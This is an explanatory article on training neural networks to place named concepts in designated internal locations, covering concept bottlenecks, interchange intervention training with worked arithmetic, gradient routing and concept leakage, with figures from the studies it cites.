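# Training neural networks to keep specified concepts in designated internal locations

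## What does it mean to give a concept a designated place in a network?

Imposed localization means training a neural network so that a concept the developer has named ends up in a part of the network the developer has chosen. The concept is a property that a person can label, such as "this text is about virology". Its designated location may be one neuron, a slice of a layer or a block of the network's parameters. Ordinary training corrects a network's outputs without specifying the steps in between, so anyone who wants to know where a concept ended up has to search for it afterwards, which is called post-hoc interpretability. Imposed localization is meant to make this search unnecessary, so that people who want to monitor, alter or delete a concept already know where to find it.

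A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and they vary with the input. A neuron is one entry in a layer's list of activations. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Each training step computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning continues this process on a network that has already been trained, usually with less data and a narrower aim.

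Most language models are transformers. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Attention blocks carry information between tokens, and MLP blocks process each token separately through a much wider hidden layer. Barez and colleagues use "concept" for any reusable unit of information, whether or not humans have a word for it. Imposed localization covers fewer concepts, because a developer can only assign a place to something that somebody can label.

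### Why ordinary training leaves the place open

Suppose a layer outputs a list of activations h, and the next layer begins by multiplying h by a matrix W. If we rotate the activations to Rh and replace W with WR⁻¹, where R⁻¹ reverses the rotation, the next layer computes WR⁻¹Rh. This equals Wh, the same result as before.

For example, a layer might have two neurons. The first is 1 when a text is about virology and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 when the text is formal and 0 otherwise. The next layer computes one output, three times the first neuron plus the second, so its weights are W = (3, 1). Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes the first neuron to 0.71 × (virology − formal) and the second to 0.71 × (virology + formal). The output stays the same if the weights change to (1.41, 2.83).

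| Text | Original neurons | Rotated neurons | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Virology only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 3 |
| Formal only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 4 |

The two networks give the same output in every row, so a loss that depends only on outputs is the same for both, and training on it does not push either network towards the other. Their internals differ, however. In the rotated network, the first neuron is 0 for both a formal virology paper and a casual note about the weather. Zeroing the first neuron of the original network removes virology's contribution to the output and leaves formality's unchanged. Zeroing it in the rotated network only cuts virology's contribution from 3 to 2, and doubles formality's from 1 to 2.

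Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, measured the effect on real activations from layer 12 of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. A loss that compares the original activations with a rotated copy, number by number, reached about 700,000, even though a matching change to the later weights would preserve what the network computes. In a transformer, the rotation has to cover every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) derives this whole-network rotation from the fact that RMSNorm, a common rescaling step, gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after it, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the outputs do not change. Han notes that a general rotation cancels only approximately when the rescaling step also has a separate learned gain for each coordinate.

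*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) goes further and proposes that separately trained transformers of the same architecture differ by such a rotation. The evidence comes from small models, the largest being Pythia-70m, so this is still a hypothesis. If it is right, knowing what an axis represents after one training run is little help in predicting what it will represent after the next, except along directions that shared input and output weights fix.

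Elementwise nonlinearities, functions that act on each neuron separately, take away much of this freedom. If a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is added just after the two neurons, the original network is unaffected because its neurons are never negative. In the rotated network, the formal-only text gives the first neuron a value of −0.71, which the ReLU sets to 0, so the output becomes 2 instead of 1. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the changes that can still be made without altering the output. Between two purely linear layers, any invertible change of coordinates is allowed. With ReLU, a developer can reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive factor, and with tanh, another common nonlinearity, reorder them and flip their signs. Barez and colleagues accordingly say that the hidden layer of an MLP block has a privileged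 basis, meaning that its individual axes matter to the computation, while the residual stream has none.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that a privileged basis emerges in practice even in the residual stream, and cites earlier work that attributes this to Adam, the usual optimizer, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. But neither ReLU nor Adam determines which axis represents virology. The neurons can still be reordered without changing what the network computes, so any of several thousand would do equally well.

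Because of this indifference, a developer can sometimes impose a location on a concept without changing the task loss. If a network already represents virology along some direction in a linear space, a rotation can align that direction with any chosen axis. But rotations preserve angles, so they cannot put two concepts on separate axes unless their directions were already perpendicular, and they do not help with a concept that has no single direction. Both problems are likely in real models. Barez and colleagues describe evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular (the superposition hypothesis, which they stress is unproven for large language models), and that some concepts occupy curved surfaces or several subspaces at once.

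### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers usually look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such encoder with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for an encoder trained on both tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. In a companion experiment, starting from random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from about 82% to 61%.

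The gap persists in much larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer factual questions wrongly, and split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Deleting features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of answers, while deleting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the ranking and the deletion use separate halves of the data, the difference shrinks to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar gap in Gemma,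 where a probe can detect whether a past gain or loss counts as realized, but pushing activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

To test whether a network uses what is stored in a designated place, researchers have to change the activations there and see whether behaviour changes. A change shows that the network was using something in that place, but the absence of one is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues caution, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Some purposes do not require the network to use the designated place at all. A detector, for example, only has to signal when the concept is present.

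### Three ways to impose a place

One approach supervises the location's value. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, then add a concept loss that penalises differences between each neuron's value and its concept's label. In the joint version, training minimises the task loss plus the concept loss weighted by λ. The concept loss breaks the tie in the two-neuron example. If the first neuron's target is the virology label, its mean squared error over the four texts is 0 in the original network and 0.40 in the rotated one.

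A network can predict a concept correctly without using that prediction to produce its final answer. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts the concepts on a side branch, editing those predictions has no effect on the final answer. Their design therefore computes the final answer entirely from the concept layer.

Interchange intervention training supervises how the network's output changes when the contents of a designated location are replaced. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, start from a causal model, a small diagram of how the answer should depend on intermediate variables, and assign each variable to a part of the network. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while replacing the contents of one part with what that part produced on a different input. Training moves the network's output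 towards what the causal model gives under the same swap.

Their toy case shows that a network can behave correctly without keeping each concept in its designated place. The network computes "A and B" by adding two internal numbers, one meant to stand for A and the other for B, and answering true when the sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. When A is false and B is true, the number for B is 0.5. Replacing the number for A with 0.45, its value when A is true and B is false, should make both variables count as true, but the sum is 0.95, so the network answers false. It agrees with the causal model on only 81.25% of such swaps because each number also depends slightly on the other variable.

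Gradient routing controls which data may update the location, rather than penalising internal values. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues leave the forward calculation unchanged and multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the training example, usually 1 to let an update through and 0 to block it. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter transformer and blocked the gradient on all but one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 wherever the next token was "California". After training, adding a number to that coordinate steered the model towards text about California. Tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also aligned with the coordinate, although the routing never applied to them. This uptake of related but unlabelled material is called absorption. Until recently such experiments were small, but *Gradient Routing Localizes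 and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning.

The methods require different things from the developer. A concept bottleneck needs concept labels on its training examples. Interchange intervention training needs a causal model good enough to supply the right answer after a swap, which is hard to provide outside simple, well-defined tasks. Gradient routing needs only a rough sorting of the data, and absorption means it can work even when that sorting is incomplete. It also constrains what the location will contain the least, since the loss doesn't specify what values it should hold.

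### A place in activations or a place in parameters

A concept can be located in a network's activations or in its parameters. Its representation has a place in the activations if the value of a particular neuron or direction tracks the concept on the current input. Concept bottlenecks work at this level, as does Steerling-8B, a language model that sends its predictions through a layer of named concepts. Knowledge has a place in the parameters if particular weights hold what the network has learned about a subject, regardless of the current input.

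In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designate a set of parameters to hold knowledge they want to be able to remove. In each block of a small transformer, they reserve 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units for text containing that knowledge, called forget data. Forget data can update only those weights. The reserved weights are set to zero on text labelled as retain data, which contains the knowledge to be kept, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Permanently zeroing these weights after training is meant to remove the unwanted knowledge, which makes the method appealing for dual-use subjects such as virology.

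A concept can have a designated place in a network's activations without having one in its parameters, and vice versa. A neuron's activation can track virology perfectly even if the weights that recognise viruses are spread through all the earlier layers, and silencing the neuron leaves those weights intact. Conversely, a block of parameters can hold most of a model's knowledge about viruses without containing any single number that a person could interpret. Training methods also differ in whether they block gradients at the activations or the parameters. Shilov and colleagues note that blocking them at the activations, as Cloud and colleagues do, still lets forget data update the matrices that carry an MLP block's output back to the residual stream. Masking the gradients of the parameters themselves prevents those updates.

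### Four tests

A claim that a method has given a concept its own place breaks down into four separate claims:

1. The concept is in its place. For an activation, the value there matches the label on new examples. For parameters, the network performs worse on the subject without them.
2. Nothing else is there. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its effect on the output may be perfectly predictable, and its name is still misleading.
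3. The concept is nowhere else. No other part of the network supplies the same information or ability.
4. The network uses the concept from there. Changing the contents of the location changes the output in the way the concept's meaning implies.

Designating a concept's location before training makes it easier to test whether the network uses the concept, because researchers don't have to search for a mapping between the network and their hypothesis. Post-hoc researchers do have to search for one, and Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model.

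Showing that something is absent is harder. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the second. They then trained an extra decoder on each half alone. The decoder for the second half could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. This is notable because an ordinary compressor trained on only one group of digits also encodes the other group well. Still, the blur shows only that this decoder failed to recover 0 to 4, and a stronger one might have succeeded. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a probe's low accuracy does not establish that a property is missing.

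Published definitions tend to be strictest about whether the network uses the designated part in its computation. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic when its interpretable parts lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them alters the output. Madsen and colleagues add further requirements, including an accurate description of each variable and a minimum share of the prediction that the named variables must account for. Neither definition rules out a second copy of the concept in some unnamed part of the network. A second copy defeats removal, because the knowledge survives the deletion. It matters for monitoring if the model can act on the copy while the monitored location stays inactive. A duplicate may not matter to a developer who only wants to turn a concept up, for whom the greater risk is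 also turning up whatever else shares the location.

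## How does interchange intervention training assign a causal role?

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a network to use the designated location, so a concept that is only readable there does not satisfy the training objective.

### Causal models and swaps

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this definition to build a general theory of when a simple model faithfully describes a complicated one. In the basic case, intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons, so the same operation works on both a three-variable diagram and a large network.

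The developer's causal model C comes with an alignment Π, which maps each intermediate variable V to a set of neurons Π(V) in the network N. The alignment stays fixed during training.

In an interchange intervention, or swap, the network runs on one input, the base b, while the neurons Π(V) hold the values they took on another input, the source s. Call the resulting output N(b, s, Π(V)), and call the result of the same operation on the causal model C(b, s, V). The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment if, for every pair of inputs,

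C(b, s, V) = κ(N(b, s, Π(V)))

where κ converts the network's raw output into an answer, for example by picking the class with the highest score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the equation holds. The IIT loss sums the mismatch over pairs:

L = Σ Loss(C(b, s, V), N(b, s, Π(V)))

The mismatch is usually measured with cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives a lower probability to the causal model's answer. Developers add this loss to the ordinary task loss. They don't have to specify what values the neurons should hold, because the causal model supplies the right answer after each swap and any encoding that produces those answers works.

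The number of pairs is the square of the number of inputs, so researchers have to test a sample; 10,000 inputs give 100 million pairs. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that high accuracy supports the correspondence on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact abstraction. Accuracy also measures only the final output, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that it ignores the causal model's other variables and the rules that connect them.

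### One update to the AND network

The network for "A and B" from the previous section is small enough that we can check every swap by hand. With true as 1 and false as 0, its two internal numbers are 0.45A + 0.05B, which stands for A, and 0.05A + 0.5B, which stands for B. The network adds these numbers with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, and answers true if the result is above zero. Geiger and colleagues then apply a single IIT update.

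| A, B | Number for A, before | Number for B, before | Number for A, after | Number for B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.5512 | 0.6012 |
| True, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5012 | 0.05 |
| False, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.5512 |
| False, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source for each variable, so there are 32 swaps. Of the 16 swaps that replace the number for A, four should give true, because A is true in the source and B is true in the base. The sums in those four cases are 1.05, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.95, and only the first exceeds 1, so three swaps fail. The 12 swaps that should give false all do. Swapping the number for B produces three failures in the same way. With six failures in 32 swaps, the accuracy is 81.25%.

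The update uses the worst of these failures, the swap from the previous section with "false, true" as the base and "true, false" as the source. Its score is −0.05, just short of true. The published new weights match one gradient step on the logistic loss (cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer) with a learning rate of 0.1. A score of −0.05 corresponds to a 48.75% probability of true, so the error is 0.5125, and multiplying it by the learning rate gives a step of 0.05125. This raises the bias to −0.9488, the weight between A and its own number to 0.5012, and the weight between B and its own number to 0.5512. The output weights become 1.0231 and 1.0256.

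Repeating the swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, which is about 0.13, so the answer is true. That is the lowest score of any swap that should give true. The highest score of any swap that should give false is about −0.28, so all 32 swaps give the right answer and the accuracy is 100%.

However, the two small weights of 0.05 have not changed. The number for A is still 0.5512 when B is true and 0.5012 when B is false, so an observer could read B from the location assigned to A. The final threshold keeps this difference from affecting the output, so even perfect interchange intervention accuracy does not show that a location is free of concept leakage.

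### Why the weights below a swap get two updates

During a swap, the values at the designated location come from the source run and the rest of the layer comes from the base run. Suppose θ stands for the weights below that layer. The output depends on θ through both runs, so the chain rule gives a gradient with two terms:

dL/dθ = (∂L/∂location) · (d location(s)/dθ) + (∂L/∂rest) · (d rest(b)/dθ)

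Training works backwards from the loss and updates the weights above the swap as usual. At the swap, the calculation splits into two branches, one through the source and the other through the base. Both branches use the same lower weights, so these weights receive two corrections. The AND network is too shallow to show this, because the weights that produce the number for A are corrected only through the source and those that produce the number for B only through the base.

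The source term pushes the lower layers to write the variable at the designated location in a form that later layers can use regardless of what the rest of the layer contains. The base term acts on everything outside that location. If the base run leaves its own copy of A in another neuron and later layers rely on it, the answer after the swap will be wrong, and the loss will discourage the network from using that copy.

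### Three experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tested the method on a puzzle called MNIST-PVR, in which each image is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The answer is the top-right digit if the value is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9. The causal model has one variable for each digit's identity. The network was ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and the alignment assigned each digit's variable to one quadrant of an early layer.

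The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions. For example, 1, 2 and 3 never appear at the top right. The test measures whether the network handles the missing combinations. One comparison method, multi-task training, attaches a small classifier to each quadrant and trains the whole network so that the classifier can identify the digit there. Another, data augmentation, pastes quadrants from one image into another and uses the causal model to label the result.

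| Training | Test accuracy | Interchange accuracy, training data | Interchange accuracy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Data augmentation | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| IIT without typed swaps | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| IIT | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| IIT and multi-task | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The multi-task row supports the case for supervising how the network uses a value, because making each digit readable in its quadrant did not improve test accuracy. But without typed swaps, the network followed the causal model almost perfectly on the training data and still failed the test. A typed swap can move a value between any two variables of the same type, so it can take a 2 from the bottom left and put it at the top right, where no training image has one. An ordinary swap only exchanges top right with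 top right, so later layers never receive the missing combination. Most of the improvement in generalisation therefore seems to come from training on new combinations, which data augmentation also provides, and IIT's lead over augmentation is about three percentage points.

In the second task, ReaSCAN, a network receives a grid world and a command, such as "walk to a small red circle", and must produce the right sequence of actions. Geiger and colleagues split a 75-number vector into three equal parts for the target's size, colour and shape, and a 100-number vector into halves for the vertical and horizontal distances to it. The tests used descriptions, directions and sequence lengths that were absent from the training data. The table gives the share of action sequences that were entirely correct.

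| Training | New colour and shape | New size and shape | New direction | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.98% | 41.67% | 0.00% | 5.72% |
| Multi-task | 76.91% | 39.46% | 0.00% | 9.05% |
| IIT | 74.12% | 65.65% | 0.26% | 10.20% |
| IIT and multi-task | 80.37% | 74.84% | 14.72% | 25.82% |

IIT helped most with new sizes and barely helped with new directions. Combining it with multi-task training gave the best result in every column. The combination's interchange intervention accuracy was 70.73% and 75.34% on the two attribute tests, but 11.79% and 8.49% on the other two. The causal model therefore describes the network's behavior poorly on those last two tests.

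In the third task, MQNLI, the network must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The network was BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and the intermediate variable was the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases. IIT brought both ordinary accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the designated location was in layer 6 or later. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but its interchange accuracy was very low. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a network can learn the task fully without storing the variable in the location the developer chose.

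The experiments also show that developers cannot choose the location freely. In BERT, aligning the variable with the first few layers lowered accuracy, plausibly because a position above one sentence's verb needs several rounds of attention to gather the relevant information from the other sentence. In ResNet18, layers close to the output did not work, and each quadrant had to sit directly above its own digit. Convolutions keep information near its original position in the image, which is why even standard training reached 88.80% interchange accuracy on the training data. For ReaSCAN, Geiger and colleagues report that the choice of mapping and even how they paired the examples substantially affected the results.

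### What zero loss guarantees

If the IIT loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This follows because no term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means every term is zero. As long as a zero term means that the network's answer and the causal model's answer agree, they agree after every swap.

The reverse does not hold, and Geiger and colleagues consider this an advantage because they do not expect losses to reach zero. In the AND example, the loss on the hardest swap only falls from 0.72 to 0.63 while accuracy reaches 100%. Cross-entropy cannot reach zero with finite scores, since that would require a probability of exactly 1. For a real network, the guarantee is therefore an ideal, and the evidence is accuracy measured on a sample. The guarantee also covers only one variable at a time. The definition folds the causal model's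 other intermediate variables into the remaining rules, so zero loss for each variable separately does not establish what happens when several change at once.

A more basic limit is that somebody has to know the causal model. Tomaszewski (2026) notes in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* that the researcher supplies the structure and IIT imposes it. If the structure is wrong, IIT imposes the error, a risk that Esponera and Cinà (2025) point out for medical uses in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*. In the virology example, it is hard to write a causal model at all. If a developer takes the value of "this text is about virology" from one web page and inserts it while a model reads another, nobody can write down which word should come next.

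### Parts outside the alignment

IIT swaps only the neurons in the alignment, so it never directly tests the others. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) shows that these other neurons can still take part in the calculation. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 might have one aligned neuron that holds 3x and two unaligned neurons that hold x and −x. If the output adds all three to 2, the unaligned pair cancels, and every swap of the aligned neuron gives the right answer. But replacing one of the pair with its value from another input changes the output, so the causal model leaves out part of the network's computation.

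Gupta and colleagues' variant, strict IIT, adds a strictness loss, which penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base input when an unaligned part of the network is swapped. They compared it with plain IIT on 16 small transformers trained to carry out known algorithms. Unaligned attention heads and MLP blocks often affected the output under plain IIT but had little effect under strict IIT. The strict IIT networks also reached 100% accuracy on the validation data for swaps of both aligned and unaligned parts.

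The strictness loss makes unaligned parts irrelevant only on inputs like those in training, and even there they may contribute a constant. In ablation tests by Gupta and colleagues, only the aligned parts mattered when each part's activations were replaced with their average, but some unaligned parts also mattered when the activations were set to zero. They suggest that the network may not fully have the imposed structure, or that zeroing is an unreliable test, which is a common view. A part can also carry information without affecting the output, so strict IIT would not remove an unused copy of a concept, and later training could bring that copy into use.

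Gupta and colleagues built 86 transformers with known internal structure so that others can check whether post-hoc interpretability search tools find it. Tiny models are acceptable for this purpose. Each does a single job, and the largest design described in detail has six layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

### States that no input produces

A swap can put a network into a state that never occurs naturally. In the AND example, the swapped state is (0.45, 0.50), which none of the four inputs produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is close to unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre. They prove that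 swapping coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the axes. A box would require every value of one coordinate to occur with every value of the others, which is unlikely for concepts that tend to appear together.

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural internal states harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the output may then match the causal model for the wrong reason. Their argument is about analyzing networks that have already been trained. The problem is somewhat less serious for IIT, which trains the network on the swapped states and uses the ordinary task loss to check the natural ones. But neither loss requires the network to process both kinds of state in the same way. A network with enough capacity could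 use different pathways for natural and swapped states, and interchange intervention accuracy would not reveal it.

Their remedy is an extra loss that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this loss reduced the difference between swapped and natural states without lowering accuracy. However, they froze the model's weights and trained only the mapping between its activations and the causal variables.

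### When the alignment is unrestricted

Learned mappings of this kind are open to a stronger objection. In the best-known technique, distributed alignment search, researchers learn a transformation of a trained network's activations that puts the causal variables in separate coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation can be any invertible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. The transformation itself can then perform the algorithm's computation. The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network solves the task.

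This also happened in practice, even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues took randomly initialised Pythia language models, which cannot do anything useful, and searched them for an algorithm that identifies which of two people in a sentence receives an object. With a sufficiently complex transformation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. The proof shows only that a perfect transformation exists. Researchers may not be able to find one from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs.

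The result does not carry over to IIT with a fixed alignment. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem disappears if the transformation has to be linear, and choosing particular neurons in advance is stricter, since it allows no transformation. IIT adjusts the network's own weights instead of a separate transformation, so if training makes the chosen neurons behave like variable A under swaps, that is a fact about the network. But as noted earlier, accuracy measured from the outputs of sampled swaps is compatible with more than one internal mechanism.

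### Variants and uses

Most later work supplies the causal model in some easier way or picks a task, such as spelling, where one already exists. Most language models read chunks of words rather than letters. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave each letter of a chunk its own 16 numbers in a 512-number hidden state and kept the last 256 numbers for everything else. When the task is to reverse a string, a typed swap might replace the third letter of "abc" with the first letter of "def", which changes the correct output from "cba" to "dba". On tasks that also needed meaning and context, such as correcting a misspelling within a sentence, the trained models beat models that read letters directly, but they lost to those models on pure letter manipulation.

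Huang and colleagues knew where the model stored each letter, so they could also write to those locations. For a chunk the model had not seen in training, they averaged the 16 numbers for each letter over known chunks and inserted the averages in the right slots.

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written causal model with another network. Versions of BERT with three and six layers were trained to match the 12-layer original, both on normal inputs and after corresponding swaps in both networks. For the six-layer version, the best variant reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 15.69 to 13.45 compared with ordinary distillation. It also raised the score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 75.80 to 77.14. This method removes the need to know the causal model, but it gives up the named concepts, because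 the small network's layers correspond to layers of the large network, and what those represent is also unknown.

Esponera and Cinà took their causal model from an existing simulator of blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. They built a small network with 13 modules, one for each of the simulator's physiological quantities, and trained it to predict simulated patients' glucose after breakfast. IIT lowered the error at all four time horizons, most clearly at 30 and 45 minutes. Splitting the loss by variable also showed which parts of the physiology the network had captured. To make the simulator fit the method, they compressed its time steps into one and deleted terms that created feedback loops, so the imposed structure is a simplified version of the one that regulators accepted.

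The largest model trained with an IIT loss appears to be the explainer in *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025), which writes explanations for a classifier that takes both images and text. Its training adjusts about 450 million parameters, including those of the language model GPT-2 small. But the swaps take place only in a small copy of the classifier's final layers. Each step uses a random 20% of the neurons in that copy, and none of them has a named concept. Among these experiments, the largest network trained with a named variable in its main body is still BERT in the original paper, with about 110 million parameters.

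In larger language models, researchers have mostly used interchange losses to search for existing features. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains a non-linear map from a model's activations to a chosen feature without changing the model. This is post-hoc interpretability, and the warning from Sutter and colleagues applies to it directly. By comparison, researchers have already used gradient routing to train models nearly 300 times the size of BERT.

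## How do concept bottlenecks work, and what leaks past them?

At least for image classifiers, where most of the work has been done, a concept bottleneck is much easier to apply than interchange intervention training because it needs concept labels rather than a causal model. The labels specify what a neuron's value should predict, but they don't limit what other information it can carry. Researchers have studied the resulting concept leakage since 2021.

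### Two stages, three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues studied a model with two parts. A concept predictor g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into one score per concept. A label predictor f turns those scores into the final answer, f(g(x)). Each training example has true concept values c and a true label y. The concept loss compares g(x) with c, and the task loss compares f(g(x)) with y, usually by squared error for quantities and cross-entropy for categories.

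- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true c. The parts are only connected after training.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f on g's predictions.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising task loss + λ × concept loss.

As λ approaches 0, joint training turns into ordinary training, and as λ grows it approaches sequential training. Of the three methods, only joint training allows the task loss to change the concept scores.

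Koh and colleagues tested the design on grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They also tested it on identifying 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. They measured the standard model's concept errors with linear probes trained on it afterwards.

| Training | Knee grade error (RMSE) | Bird species error | Knee concept error (RMSE) | Bird concept error |
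|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. On the bird photos, the bottleneck did lower accuracy, but joint training mostly removed the drop. The bottleneck also helped when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto a characteristic background and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint model misclassified 48.2% of those birds, compared with 62.7% for the standard model.

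### Correcting a concept at test time

Suppose f classifies arthritis as severe when 3 × narrowing + 2 × spur − 3 is above zero. For one X-ray, g outputs 0.8 for narrowing and 0.7 for spur. The total is 2.4 + 1.4 − 3 = 0.8, so the answer is "severe". A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is an artefact of the image and sets that score to 0. The total falls to −0.6 and the answer changes to "not severe". The radiologist only had to know what the second score stands for, and didn't have to retrain anything.

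Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the recorded concept labels instead of having experts correct the model. On the knee task, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on the bird task also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes. The bird result is optimistic because each "correction" also reveals something about the species. The dataset's attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same majority-vote labels.

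Accurate concept and label predictions don't guarantee that correcting a model's concepts will help. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when true values replaced its concept predictions, because its scores no longer matched the concepts closely. Independent models gained the most when every concept was corrected, since their label predictors had trained on true values, but they were slightly worse on knees without corrections. Corrections were also less effective when the label predictor was linear instead of a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

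### How 0.62 and 0.58 come to mean different things

Leakage is easiest to follow with a single concept, "has black wings", and two species that both have them.

1. The concept predictor outputs a soft score between 0 and 1, which depends on how far a photograph lies from the boundary between black wings and other wings. Anything that shifts this distance shifts the score, including lighting and gloss.
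2. Species B happens to have slightly glossier wings. Its photographs score 0.58, while those of species A score 0.62. Both scores are above 0.5, so both mean "yes", and both are correct.
3. The label predictor learns to compute 100 × (score − 0.60) and to answer A when the result is positive. This gives +2 for species A and −2 for species B, which correspond to an 88% and a 12% probability of A.

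The true value of the black-wings concept is 1 for both species, so a label predictor given only true values would have to guess between them. This predictor is right every time, and anyone reading its explanation would wrongly conclude that black wings distinguish the two species.

| Photograph | True concept value | Soft score | Result for A | Result after correcting the score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
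| Species A | 1 | 0.62 | +2 | +40 |
| Species B | 1 | 0.58 | −2 | +40 |

The last column shows how leakage undermines correction. If a user truthfully tells the model that species B has black wings, the model becomes certain that the bird is species A.

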